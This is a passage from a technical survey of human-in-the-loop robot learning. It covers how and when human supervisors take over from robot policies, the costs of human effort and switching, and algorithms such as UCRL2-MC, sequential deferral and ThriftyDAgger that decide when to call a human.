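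On held-out human data, the progress gate caught 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. The single-action rule caught 45%, with 11% of its predictions correct. Random guessing at the human takeover rate scored about 8% on both measures. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not include MILE's model in this comparison.

A simulated supervisor that predicts individual takeovers badly can still be useful if it shows which learning methods work best with people. Researchers tested this by having four participants each train six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all. They ranked the methods by final success, then did the same with three simulated supervisors. Only the progress gate reproduced the human ranking exactly, with a rank correlation of 1.0.

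There are 720 ways to order six methods, so a perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck. But it is a single match, and four other people might have produced a different ranking. Two methods failed to learn in the time allowed and two others were versions of the team's own method, so small differences may have decided part of the order. The tasks also came from the same benchmark as the data behind the gate. The result is encouraging for simple grasping and placing, but it doesn't show whether the gate would rank methods correctly for driving or for longer tasks.

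The choice of supervisor changed how the methods ranked. HG-DAgger, for example, ranked higher under the single-action rule than with real people. This is a reason to discount the simulated results for RLIF and MILE, where the supervisor followed a rule that suited the method being tested.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) is a larger study, covering 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Participants watched a robot arm put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour, and could grab the arm and move it at any time. A model that used seven features of the motion predicted their corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of the path. Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the episode. However, both models had access to that history, so the comparison is better evidence that people attend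 to several things at once.

The predictions mostly improved when the team removed distance to the goal, and got worse when it removed the efficiency of the path or the direction of travel. This seems at odds with the progress gate, but the arm followed planned paths and went wrong by heading for the wrong hole or landing slightly off target, so it had little opportunity to get stuck as a half-trained policy does.

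### Late takeovers

Many people in Wang and colleagues' study waited until the arm had nearly finished before taking over. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that data from takeovers after an error mostly show recovery.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured how much late takeovers harm learning, using a simulated humanoid supervised by a program. HG-DAgger policies trained on equal amounts of data scored 4,165 with quick takeovers, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

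Zhu and colleagues model a late takeover as a matter of tolerance. They assume that the person has a private cost c* for each action and adds up the costs over the last w steps. The person takes over at step t when

c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α

An attentive person has a low threshold α, and a distracted or trusting person has a high one. A single serious error can exceed the threshold at once. Suppose that each step of the peg episode from step 8 onward adds 1 to the sum and the earlier steps add nothing. With α at 4, the sum first exceeds the threshold at step 12, when the person took over. With α at 2, the person would have taken over at step 10.

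The learner has to infer the costs from which stretches of an episode ended in a takeover. The person helps by rating each takeover afterward from 1 to 4. A 1 means the policy had made a minor mistake, a 2 means it had made a serious one, a 3 means failure was imminent, and a 4 means the takeover came too late to prevent failure. The ratings serve as values of α.

The learner then compares pairs of stretches. If stretch A ended in a takeover at a threshold of 3, its cost was more than 3. If stretch B passed without a takeover at a threshold of 2, its cost was at most 2, so A cost more than B. With the thresholds swapped, either stretch could have cost more, and the learner draws no conclusion. It fits a cost function to the valid comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of learning from pairwise choices:

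P(A cost more than B) = exp(C_A) ÷ (exp(C_A) + exp(C_B))

C_A and C_B are the learned costs summed over each stretch. A single comparison doesn't show which step was bad, but a harmless action will also turn up in stretches that end well, which keeps its learned cost down.

Because these comparisons were not enough by themselves, the team also added random noise to the human's actions and trained the cost function to output the size of the noise. The policy then learns to copy the human's actions and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

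Human experts supervised the method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, in a driving simulator. A failure in the table means that the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failures | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failures | Left turn: completed | Left turn: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
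| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

The gain was by far the largest on the highway, where the team had also collected the most takeovers, over 2,200. On the left turn, the method reduced failures slightly but did not complete more turns. Expert Intervention Learning did poorly because of its fixed window. Zhu and colleagues had marked all of the last 30 steps before a takeover as bad, and many of those steps were probably sound.

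During collection, the team gave the experts a target level of tolerance for each episode. When the learner used these targets instead of the experts' own ratings, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%, which was still better than the other methods.

On the humanoid, the method scored 3,863 with late takeovers, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger. But the simulated supervisor followed the same summed-cost rule that the method assumes. A method that learned from ordinary preferences between stretches scored 3,739, only 124 points lower, which is a small gap given how much the scores varied.

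The summed-cost rule and the progress gate can both explain why the person in the peg episode waited. They differ when a policy makes a mistake and then fixes it. The summed cost includes the mistake until the window has moved past it, but the value used by the progress gate recovers as soon as the robot does. Zhu and colleagues saw experts wait to see whether the car would correct itself, which fits the progress gate better.

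It is also unclear how tolerance changes as a policy improves. Zhu and colleagues raised the target over time because they assumed that people come to trust a better policy and watch it less closely. Wang and colleagues, however, report that people in their earlier work stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent.

### Patience and inattention

A late takeover can also be a sign of experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the robot get into the same trouble at the same moment, and each person could help once per tunnel by setting a new waypoint. Novices stepped in earliest, while intermediate and experienced people waited until the robot was closer to getting stuck.

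Patience seemed to help. The robot explored significantly more ground with help from the two more experienced groups than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference overall and sometimes reduced the area covered. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did best without help. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8. Only five participants were experienced, and nobody steered the robot directly, so the study is more informative about timing than about skill at the controls.

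Some delays are lapses. In Zhu and colleagues' driving sessions, the experts occasionally failed to react in time, or took control too late to prevent a crash. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, argue that such lapses are hard to avoid because the person has to stay vigilant and react quickly without knowing how many attempts the policy will need to become good enough. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure attention or reaction time.

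Reported delays vary widely. Sirius allows for about two seconds between a mistake and the takeover, while one participant in the tunnel study deliberately gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. A fixed look-back window cannot suit both delays, and the recording alone does not show whether a delay came from patience or distraction.

### Clumsy corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored how well people steered after taking over. When the only reward comes at the end, the value of an action depends on how many steps remain after it, so Q*(s, a) is proportional to γ^n(s, a), where n(s, a) is that number of steps. The team could therefore convert values into steps and compare each action with the best one, a*:

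score = n(s, a) ÷ n(s, a*)

A perfect action scores 1. People's corrections averaged 3.16, while their demonstrations of the whole task averaged 1.91. In 83% of takeovers, the robot approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further from it.

The human's correction was often no better than what the robot was about to do. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases. Predictive Preference Learning assumes the human's action always has the higher value, which would be wrong almost half the time for the weakest participant.

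These scores depend on the reference critic, which may be less accurate in the awkward states where people take over and may undervalue a sound approach that the reference policy never learned. The gap between corrections and demonstrations is large, but the exact figures may be off.

The third finding is that, across about 40,000 steps of corrections, the final policy tended to choose different actions from the human's in the same states, and the critic rated the policy's choices at least as highly. Since both the people and the final policies succeeded about 70–80% of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two had settled on different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. The policies may also have become somewhat better than the people correcting them. Either way, copying every correction could pull the policy away from an approach that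 works. Their method, Q-OIL, therefore rewards the robot for the human's steps and gives only a little weight to copying them.

In simulation, the team varied the skill of the person taking over. HG-DAgger was competitive when the simulated person always succeeded, but fell behind as that person became less skilled. Its assumption that the human's actions are right therefore matters most when the supervisor is imperfect, as a real robot's supervisor is likely to be.

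### The jolt when control changes hands

Some of the clumsiness comes from the equipment. Operators often control a robot hand by wearing a glove, and the robot copies the shape of their hand. Suppose the robot is holding a drill under the policy's control while the operator's hand rests open. If control switches directly to the operator, the robot opens its hand to match and drops the drill.

In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this jolt on a robot with two arms and two five-fingered hands. Two operators repeatedly took over while the robot held a drill or a bread clip. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger. Their method copies only the movement of the operator's fingertips since the takeover, so the robot's hand stays still until the operator's hand moves. This reduced the sudden change in the hand's commands by 99.8%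 with the bread clip and about 99% with the drill.

Operators also mostly steered better after taking over. They picked up and placed small parts in 43 seconds on average, compared with 53 under the usual glove control, and failed grasps fell from eight to one over ten trials. But they pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten under the usual control, because the robot's fingers no longer matched their own exactly.

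Other teams line up the human and the robot before switching. The system in *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) hands over control only once the operator's arm and hand are close enough to the robot's. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar alignment step, followed by a two-second blend of the hand commands. Without such measures, the training data includes the operator's effort to match the robot's pose as if it were part of the correction. However, alignment delays the recorded takeover until after the person has decided to intervene, and a learner that relies on timing has to allow for that delay.

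The problem is worse when the operator controls a whole humanoid body. In *ROVE* (2026), led by XPENG Robotics, an operator in a motion-capture suit took over a humanoid that was putting bread into a toaster or erasing a whiteboard. The robot paused while the operator copied its pose, and the team later cut the pause from the recording. Even with the pause, skilled operators often hesitated, pulled the hand back or needed time to get used to the robot's position before making progress. The team calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

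Copying these corrections with HG-DAgger produced policies that did worse on both tasks than the team's starting policy. The new policies often moved hesitantly, as the operators had.

The team also tested where to put the boundary between failure and recovery. Their method marks the failure with a large penalty, normally at the end of the adaptation stage. With other settings equal, the robot erased the whiteboard in 65% of trials when the penalty came there and in 50% when it came at the moment of takeover. The difference is only three successes in 20 trials, but it agrees with the HG-DAgger result. If the first two of the four human steps in the peg episode were fumbling, a learner would do better to treat only the last two as the correction.

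Even if people steer worse during corrections, corrections can be more useful than demonstrations because they begin in states that the policy actually reaches. Li and colleagues trained one policy on an extra hour of ordinary demonstrations and others on an extra hour of corrections made with their smoother takeovers. Training on corrections raised the average score by 19% across three long tasks, with ten trials per policy on each. The best results generally came from corrections in which the human only nudged the policy's motion. They did not train a policy on corrections made with direct switching, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the smoother takeovers.

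## Pricing human effort and learning when to switch

To decide when a system should call a person, engineers have to quantify human effort and weigh it against the risk that the policy will fail without help. The usual measure captures only part of that effort.

### Watching, being interrupted and controlling

The usual measure of human effort is the takeover rate, the share of steps in which the human is in control. In the peg episode, the human steers for four of the twenty steps, so the rate is 20%. This leaves out the effort of watching and being interrupted. The human also watches the arm for eleven steps before taking over and five after handing back, and control switches twice.

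If the person had instead made four separate one-step corrections, the takeover rate would still be 20%, but control would have switched eight times. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2020) argues that if two patterns perform equally well with the same amount of human control, the one with fewer switches is better, because every switch adds to the person's mental load.

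Watching matters most in human-gated arrangements, where a person decides when to take over and so must watch all the time. A policy that needs one short takeover an hour still occupies someone for the whole hour, even though its takeover rate is close to zero. A machine-gated system can let the person do other work until it calls, but each call interrupts that work, so less watching may make each interruption more disruptive.

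Failures take up human time too, since somebody has to pick up the dropped object or free the stuck robot. Rigter and colleagues account for this by assigning a penalty of 1 to a human demonstration and 5 to a failure that a person has to clear up.

### A cost for every step

Balazadeh and colleagues turn the question of when to switch into a decision process. Their set-up is machine-gated. At each step, a switching policy picks which member of a team acts next, and the team can contain any number of people and machines. For an episode of L steps, the total cost is the sum over all steps of

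c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t−1})

Here d_t is the controller at step t. The environment cost c_e covers events in the task, such as a collision. The control cost c_c is the penalty for having d_t act for one step. The switching cost c_x is the penalty for changing from the previous controller to d_t.

The formula includes a penalty for controlling and for being interrupted, but not for watching. If the person has to watch at every step anyway, this omission doesn't affect when the system should switch, because watching would add the same penalty to every option. But it does affect whether having a person there is worthwhile at all.

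The process has two layers. In the first, the switching policy picks a controller d, and that controller takes action a in state s with probability p_d(a | s). In the second, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

The switching policy's state must include who acted last as well as the state of the task, because putting the human in control incurs a switching penalty only if the machine acted last.

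When all the probabilities are known, dynamic programming finds the best switching policy by working backward from the end of the episode. Let v_t(s, d) be the lowest expected cost from step t onward if the task is in state s and d acted last. Then

v_t(s, d) = the minimum over d′ of [ c_c(d′) + c_x(d′, d) + Σ_a p_d′(a | s) · ( c_e(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · v_{t+1}(s′, d′) ) ]

For each possible controller d′, the bracket adds the price of letting d′ act, the price of switching to d′, the expected environment cost of this step and the lowest cost of the remaining steps. The last term contains d′ because d′ will be the previous controller at the next step. v is 0 after the final step, so the computation can start there.

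An invented example with a car shows how this works. In heavy traffic, each step costs 3 if the machine drives and 1 if the human does. In light traffic, both cost 0. Human control adds 0.5 per step, and each switch costs 1. The car is near the end of a heavy stretch, with a long light stretch to follow. The table gives the total cost of each choice, including the later steps and the handback:

| Heavy steps left | Who acted last | Cost if the machine acts next | Cost if the human acts next |
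|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | Human | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Machine | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | Human | 7 | 4 |

It is best to keep the current driver when one heavy step is left, and to have the human drive when two are left, no matter who is driving now. Calling the human for a heavy stretch of k steps reduces environment costs by 2k but adds 2 for the two switches and 0.5k for the human's driving. The call lowers the total cost when 2k exceeds 2 + 0.5k, which is true for stretches of two or more steps.

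Now suppose another long stretch of heavy traffic follows a gap of light traffic. Keeping the human in control through a gap of g steps costs 0.5g, while handing back and calling the human again costs 2. The human should therefore keep control if the gap is shorter than four steps, and at exactly four the two options cost the same. A system that minimised only the takeover rate would hand back in every gap, however short.

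This makes a takeover harder for the learner to interpret. During a gap of three steps, the human drives because switching is penalized, although the machine would drive just as well. A method that treats every human step as evidence that the policy would have done worse would misjudge all three steps.

### Learning the probabilities as well

In practice, nobody knows in advance how a particular person drives or what will happen on the road as a result. Balazadeh and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2-MC (MC stands for "multiple confidence sets"), learns both while it switches control. It adapts UCRL2, a well-known general reinforcement learning algorithm.

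The algorithm counts how often each controller has taken each action in each state, and where each action has led. It uses these counts to estimate the probabilities and a range of plausible values around each one. Each range narrows roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations make it about half as wide. Before every episode, the algorithm runs the dynamic programme using the most favourable probabilities within these ranges. It then applies the resulting switching policy for one episode and adds what happened to the counts.

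Making favourable assumptions leads the algorithm to explore. If the human has rarely driven in some state, the plausible range is wide and includes excellent driving, so the switching policy tends to give the human a turn. Either the human drives well, or the new observations correct the estimate. The algorithm treats the machine the same way, so in heavy traffic the machine may need to drive badly many times before the algorithm stops choosing it, which is harmless in a simulator but hard to accept on a street.

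*Regret* is the extra cost that the system runs up while learning, compared with using the best switching policy from the start. Let T be the total number of steps, and |S|, |A| and |D| the numbers of states, actions and controllers. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

L√(|A||S||D|T) + L|S|√(|A|T)

The first term comes from learning how the controllers behave, and the second from learning how the environment responds. Both grow with the square root of T, so quadrupling the number of steps only doubles the bound, and the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

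For a single team, this guarantee is no better than that of ordinary UCRL2, whose bound is L|S|√(|D|T). UCRL2 treats "let the human act" as one action and learns only where that leads, while UCRL2-MC learns where every steering action leads. With two controllers and three steering actions, UCRL2-MC has to learn three sets of outcomes in each state, compared with two for UCRL2. The extra detail is unnecessary if the same two controllers will always share the car.

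It becomes useful when there are many cars. How a road responds to a left turn does not depend on who is steering, so teams can pool what they learn about it. Balazadeh and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that collects data from millions of drivers and wants a switching policy suited to each one. Ordinary UCRL2 cannot pool its estimates in this way, because they mix the road's behaviour with one particular driver's. For N teams that each drive for T steps, the bounds are

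UCRL2-MC: L|S|√(|A|NT) + NL√(|A||S||D|T)

UCRL2: NL|S|√(|D|T)

The term in the regret bound for learning about the road now grows with √N instead of N, where N is the number of teams. Each driver's habits still have to be learned separately, but the term for that is much smaller when there are many states. With 1,875 states, three actions and two controllers, the bound for UCRL2-MC is about 1.26 times the bound for UCRL2 with one team and about 0.43 times with ten. These are worst-case bounds with the constants left out, so they are only a rough guide to performance in practice.

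For physical systems with several candidate controllers, *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) instead computes what each controller would have done, which avoids having to try them all. The algorithm reconstructs the effect of outside disturbances from the observed motion, then simulates how each controller would have performed under the same disturbances. It picks controllers at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with their total simulated loss so far. This works for controllers that are programs, but simulating a person's driving requires a good model of that person, which is what UCRL2-MC has to learn.

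### Ten steps on a three-lane road

Balazadeh and colleagues tested UCRL2-MC in a simple driving simulation. In each ten-step episode, the car moves forward one row at a time on a three-lane road and can steer left, go straight or steer right. The penalty is 2 for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. There are about 1,900 states, each defined by the traffic level, the type of cell under the car and the types of the three cells it can reach next.

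The team trained the machine driver on roads that started without other cars, where it is nearly optimal. The human driver, also simulated, makes a noisy estimate of the cost of each of the three cells ahead and steers for the one with the lowest estimate. It is worse than the machine on an empty road and generally better in traffic.

Over 20,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC learned to leave the machine in control when traffic was low and to switch to the human as it got heavier. In heavy traffic, it used the human more often when there was no penalty for human control or switching than when the penalties were 0.2 per step of human control and 0.1 per switch. Its regret levelled off much like that of ordinary UCRL2, as the theory suggests for one team. When either the human or the machine drove alone, regret kept growing at a constant rate.

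The team then simulated ten human drivers of varying skill, each paired with the same machine. After 5,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC with shared estimates of the road had significantly lower regret than ten separate copies of UCRL2. It also did better with 100 teams on RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which a swimmer moves along a chain of six states against a current. Its relative performance worsened as the number of actions rose from 2 to 16 and improved with more controllers per team, both of which fit the bounds.

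The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it is an easy test of switching. Ten steps of human driving at 0.2 per step added a penalty of 2, the same as crossing one patch of grass, so the penalty for human effort was low. The other cars never moved, and the traffic level stayed the same from one row to the next at least 98% of the time. Because the traffic level rarely changed within an episode, the switching policy had little chance to face short gaps between stretches of heavy traffic.

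### Deciding once per episode

Rigter and colleagues avoid the switching cost by choosing one controller for the whole episode. Their system looks at the starting state and predicts how likely each controller is to succeed from there, based on how it did from similar states. The predicted human cost of using an automatic controller is

(1 − p − ασ) · (cost of a failure)

where p is the estimated chance of success, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate and α sets how much benefit of the doubt the controller gets. The human's cost is the price of a demonstration, since Rigter and colleagues assume that the human always succeeds. The system picks the controller with the lowest predicted cost. This is a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which each choice depends on the situation but is assumed not to affect later ones.

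With a penalty of 1 for a demonstration and 5 for a failure, the human controls the episode when an optimistic estimate of the automatic controller's chance of success is below 80%. With failure penalties of 3 and 7, the threshold would be about 67% and 86%. In a simulation of a robot arm pushing a block, raising the failure penalty from 3 to 7 increased the number of episodes the human controlled from 281 to 421 out of 1,200.

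The alternative was to collect all the human demonstrations first and then let the learned policy work alone. For block pushing, with a penalty of 5 per failure, the total penalty for this approach averaged 934 to 1,029, depending on the number of demonstrations, compared with 758 to 820 for the bandit. On a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door, the totals over 400 episodes were 517 for the alternative and 442 for the bandit. Both used 142 demonstrations, so the difference comes from the alternative failing 75 times and the bandit 60. Rigter and colleagues ran each method only once on the real robot, so chance may account for some of that gap.

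Choosing one controller for the whole episode is simple, and the person knows from the start whether they will be needed, but it wastes effort when only part of the episode is hard. Suppose the car in the traffic example drives for 20 steps, with five steps of heavy traffic in the middle. The machine alone would cost 15, and so would the human alone (5 for the traffic and 10 for 20 steps of control). Calling the human just for the heavy traffic would cost 9.5, including both switches. Rigter and colleagues name sequences of controllers as a next step.

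### Handing over before the damage is done

Research on *learning to defer* began with classifiers that can pass a difficult case to a human expert. Each case stands alone, so the classifier only has to compare its own likely error with the expert's. In medical treatment, today's decision affects tomorrow's patient. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, therefore compare deferring now with waiting one more step. Their rule is to defer if

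P( V(machine now) < V(expert now) − c ) > τ

V is the expected total reward if the machine or the expert acts at this step and the same rule decides who acts at all later steps. Deferring carries a fixed penalty c, and τ is a safety threshold. The probability reflects uncertainty about how the patient will respond. Because experimenting on real patients would be unsafe, the method estimates this probability from existing records by drawing many plausible models of the patient.

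In one artificial test, the reward is 1 in every state except one, where it is −5. The machine makes its mistakes a few steps before the bad state, while the reward is still 1. The sequential rule hands over to the expert at that point. A version that uses only the immediate reward hands over once the machine is in the bad state, much as the person in the peg episode took control four steps after the mistake.

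| Test | Machine alone | Expert alone | Sequential deferral | Share of steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Simulated diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, resistance to first treatment | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, different viral subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

Higher values are better, and the values exclude the penalty for deferring. The machine and expert together did better than the expert alone in every test, though the margins of error overlap in the first HIV test. The combination can beat the expert because the expert isn't better than the machine in every state. The diabetes clinician was a learned policy and the HIV tests used past records of 32,960 patients, so no doctor took part in real time.

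Joshi and colleagues' rule depends on the state and the time but not on who acted last, so it cannot include a switching cost. In the traffic example, with c at 0.5, it would call the human for a single heavy step because 1.5 is less than 3, but the two switches bring the true cost to 3.5. Leaving out switching costs may be acceptable in medicine, where months can pass between decisions, but it is a serious omission for a car or a robot arm.

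*Learning When to Stop* (2026) allows only one switch. The learned policy acts until the situation looks unfamiliar, then hands over to an expert for the rest of the episode. The guarantee covers performance over the full episode, including the expert's part, so a policy cannot score well by stopping just after it has caused an unrecoverable problem. The drawback is that the expert has to keep control for all the remaining steps, even the easy ones.

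### Where the prices come from

All these methods treat the prices as known, but none of the researchers measured them. Balazadeh and colleagues leave them to be set for each application, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that experts in the field set them.

The results can be sensitive to the choice of price. If each switch in the traffic example cost 2 instead of 1, calling the human would be worthwhile only for stretches of at least three heavy steps instead of two, and the human should keep control through gaps of up to seven steps instead of three. Setting a price also requires putting very different things on one scale, such as a minute of someone's attention and a small risk of a collision. Researchers can postpone that decision by computing the results for many prices and showing the trade-off. Joshi and colleagues plot the value of treatment against the frequency of deferral, which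 lets a hospital choose a point on the curve without first agreeing on a price.

Using the same penalty for every switch is probably too simple as well. An interruption may be more of a burden when the person is busy or the situation is hard to understand. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses a takeover penalty that can vary with the state of the system and differ between the human and the machine. The penalty represents mental load, shifts of attention and the risk of the transition itself.

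Their model also allows for a person who fails to act. If the machine has not requested a handover, the human takes control only with probability p, even when a takeover would be worthwhile. Suppose a takeover would save an amount Δ, and trying to take over costs h whether or not it happens. Leaving it to the human pays if

Δ > h ÷ p

With h at 1, an attentive person with p at 0.9 should step in if the saving Δ is above 1.11, and a distracted person with p at 0.25 only if it is above 4. The machine can also request a handover, which makes the change certain but reduces the saving by a further amount a. A request is worthwhile if (1 − p)Δ is more than a and Δ is more than h + a. For example, with Δ at 3, h at 1, a at 0.5 and p at 0.6, leaving it to the human gives an average net saving of 0.8, and a request gives 1.5.

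The system can estimate p from how often the person intervenes. In a simulation of a drone holding its altitude, switching this way gave a lower value of the cost function than leaving either controller in charge throughout. But Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet fitted p to data from real operators.

### Large state spaces

UCRL2-MC keeps a separate count for every state, which is feasible with 1,900 states. Adding one more road cell with five possible types would multiply both the number of states and the main term of the regret bound by five. A robot that sees through a camera almost never gets the same image twice, so nearly all its counts would stay at zero or one. Balazadeh and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

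Banik and Hovakimyan handle continuous states by assuming a simpler system with linear motion, quadratic costs and two controllers that respond linearly to the state x. The expected future cost under each controller then has the form xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that the designers can compute in advance, so the system doesn't need a table of states. The companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), derives switching rules for more general costs. Both analyses take the two controllers' policies as given, so someone has to supply a formula for how a human operator steers, whereas UCRL2-MC learns the operator's behavior from observation.

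### People who change and policies that improve

The basic version of UCRL2-MC assumes that a person acts the same way in a given state regardless of what happened before. Real operators often do not, since they can be hesitant or clumsy just after taking over. Balazadeh and colleagues point out that their results still hold if the human's behaviour depends on who acted one step earlier. The algorithm then keeps separate estimates for the first step after a switch. In the peg episode, this would cover step 12 but not steps 13 to 15. Covering a longer adjustment period would require adding the number of steps since the takeover to the state, which again increases the number of states.

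Recordings of people driving without interruption cannot show how they behave after an interruption. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes training in two stages. The first uses recordings of the human driving alone, which is safe because the machine never takes the controls. In the second, the human and the machine drive together, so training can account for any changes switching causes in the human's behaviour.

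Their method also trains the machine's policy together with the switching rule instead of assuming the policy is fixed, so training can focus on the states where the machine will be in control. In a simulated driving task, this did better than an extension of Balazadeh and colleagues' algorithm in which the machine had learned to drive everywhere alone. But the switching rule depends only on the current state, and the method penalizes human control but not switching, so it has the same limitation as sequential deferral.

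An improving policy is a particular problem for UCRL2-MC. Suppose the machine drives badly in heavy traffic at first, and the algorithm learns to call the human there. Engineers then retrain the machine on the human's driving, and it gets much better. The algorithm's counts still come from the old policy, and because the machine now seldom drives in heavy traffic, there are few new observations to correct them. The system may keep calling the human long after it needs to.

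Rigter and colleagues deal with this by judging the learned policy only on its results from the last 50 episodes. When the human has controlled most of those episodes, there are few recent results for the policy, so the uncertainty σ grows. The system then estimates the policy's performance more optimistically and tries it again. The window has to be short enough to reflect the policy's current ability but long enough to include enough results to judge it.

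If the policy learns from takeovers, a takeover that uses human time now may prevent many later ones. The cost formula of Balazadeh and colleagues doesn't count this benefit, which Rigter and colleagues' results suggest can be large. In a simulated task of driving a robot through a gap, their most cautious setting used 144 demonstrations and had a total cost of 358. The boldest setting used 67 but had a total cost of 438, because the policy failed more often. Collecting 130 demonstrations before letting the policy act had a slightly lower total cost than either, at 349. In the harder block-pushing task, the order was reversed, and the boldest setting had the lowest cost of the three. Rigter and colleagues think that the policy could learn the easy task from demonstrations alone, while the hard one also required practice.

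## Systems that decide for themselves when to call the human

UCRL2-MC's counts are impractical for a robot that sees through a camera. Most machine-gated systems use a simpler method, computing a warning score from the current situation and calling the human when the score passes a threshold. It is hard to find a score that rises before the damage is done and a rule for when to return control to the policy.

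### What a warning score can measure

One common score is disagreement among several copies of the policy, which HG-DAgger uses to measure doubt. Engineers train each copy on a different random sample of the demonstrations, so the copies tend to agree in states that resemble the demonstrations and to differ elsewhere. Their disagreement therefore also measures novelty. EnsembleDAgger calls the human when this disagreement is too large. Other systems measure novelty directly, as the distance between the current situation and the closest demonstration.

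But a familiar state can still be dangerous. Every demonstration of the peg task includes the moment when the peg is just above the hole, and a small error there can ruin the attempt. Some gates therefore estimate the chance that the policy will finish the task from its current state. Others detect stalled progress, much like the gate that Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted to human takeovers. *Reward-DAgger* (2026), for example, takes progress estimates from a general-purpose reward model and applies a rule to them over two timescales. Some robot policies generate actions one token at a time, as a language model generates text. For these, the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes calling the human when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

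In the peg episode, a novelty score would rise as the tilt grew beyond anything in the demonstrations, and a progress score would react once the value had stopped rising for several steps. Neither would necessarily react at step 8, when the tilt was still slight.

### A budget for calls

SafeDAgger, an early machine-gated method, trains a classifier to predict whether the policy's action would differ from the human's by more than a threshold. It uses the same prediction to call the human and to return control to the policy. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that this makes control switch back and forth too often.

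While the human is steering, LazyDAgger compares the two actions directly and hands back control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds is meant to make takeovers fewer but longer. On three simulated movement tasks, with a program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger switched 60% less often than SafeDAgger on average.

The same group then combined novelty with predicted failure in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). The method begins by cloning several copies of the policy from demonstrations, and their disagreement gives the novelty score. It also trains a critic to estimate the discounted probability that the policy will reach the goal, and defines

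risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

If the policy's values matched those in the earlier peg example, its risk would be 0.58 at step 3 and 0.79 at step 12, after the tilt.

The supervisor sets a budget α, the share of steps at which the system may call. With α at 1%, the threshold for each score is its 99th percentile over the states that the policy has visited. The system calls the human if

novelty > its threshold, or risk > its threshold

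The system calls the human when the risk is in the top 1% or the novelty score is equally extreme. The test for handing back is stricter. The risk must be below its median, and the human's and the policy's actions must differ by less than their average difference in states that the human has visited. After each episode, the system retrains the policy on the human's steps and the critic on all steps.

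Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to put a ring over a cylinder. Calls and human steps in the table are averages per successful training episode:

| Method | Calls | Human steps | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.8 | 35.1 | 49% | 12 of 20 |
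| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 49% | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

The budget limits how often the system calls the human but not how long the human stays in control, and with a budget of 1%, the human controlled about 42% of the steps. ThriftyDAgger's policy therefore had about twice as much human data per episode as HG-DAgger's. This may explain part of its lead but probably not all of it, because the version that used only risk also collected a lot of human data and did no better than the version that used only novelty.

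Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the person found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the figures were 5.1 and 21. With HG-DAgger, participants did not play the card game because they had to watch all three robots, which still completed only 5.1 tasks. This is good evidence for calling the human rather than having them watch, at least when one person supervises several robots.

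### Learning which moments deserve a call

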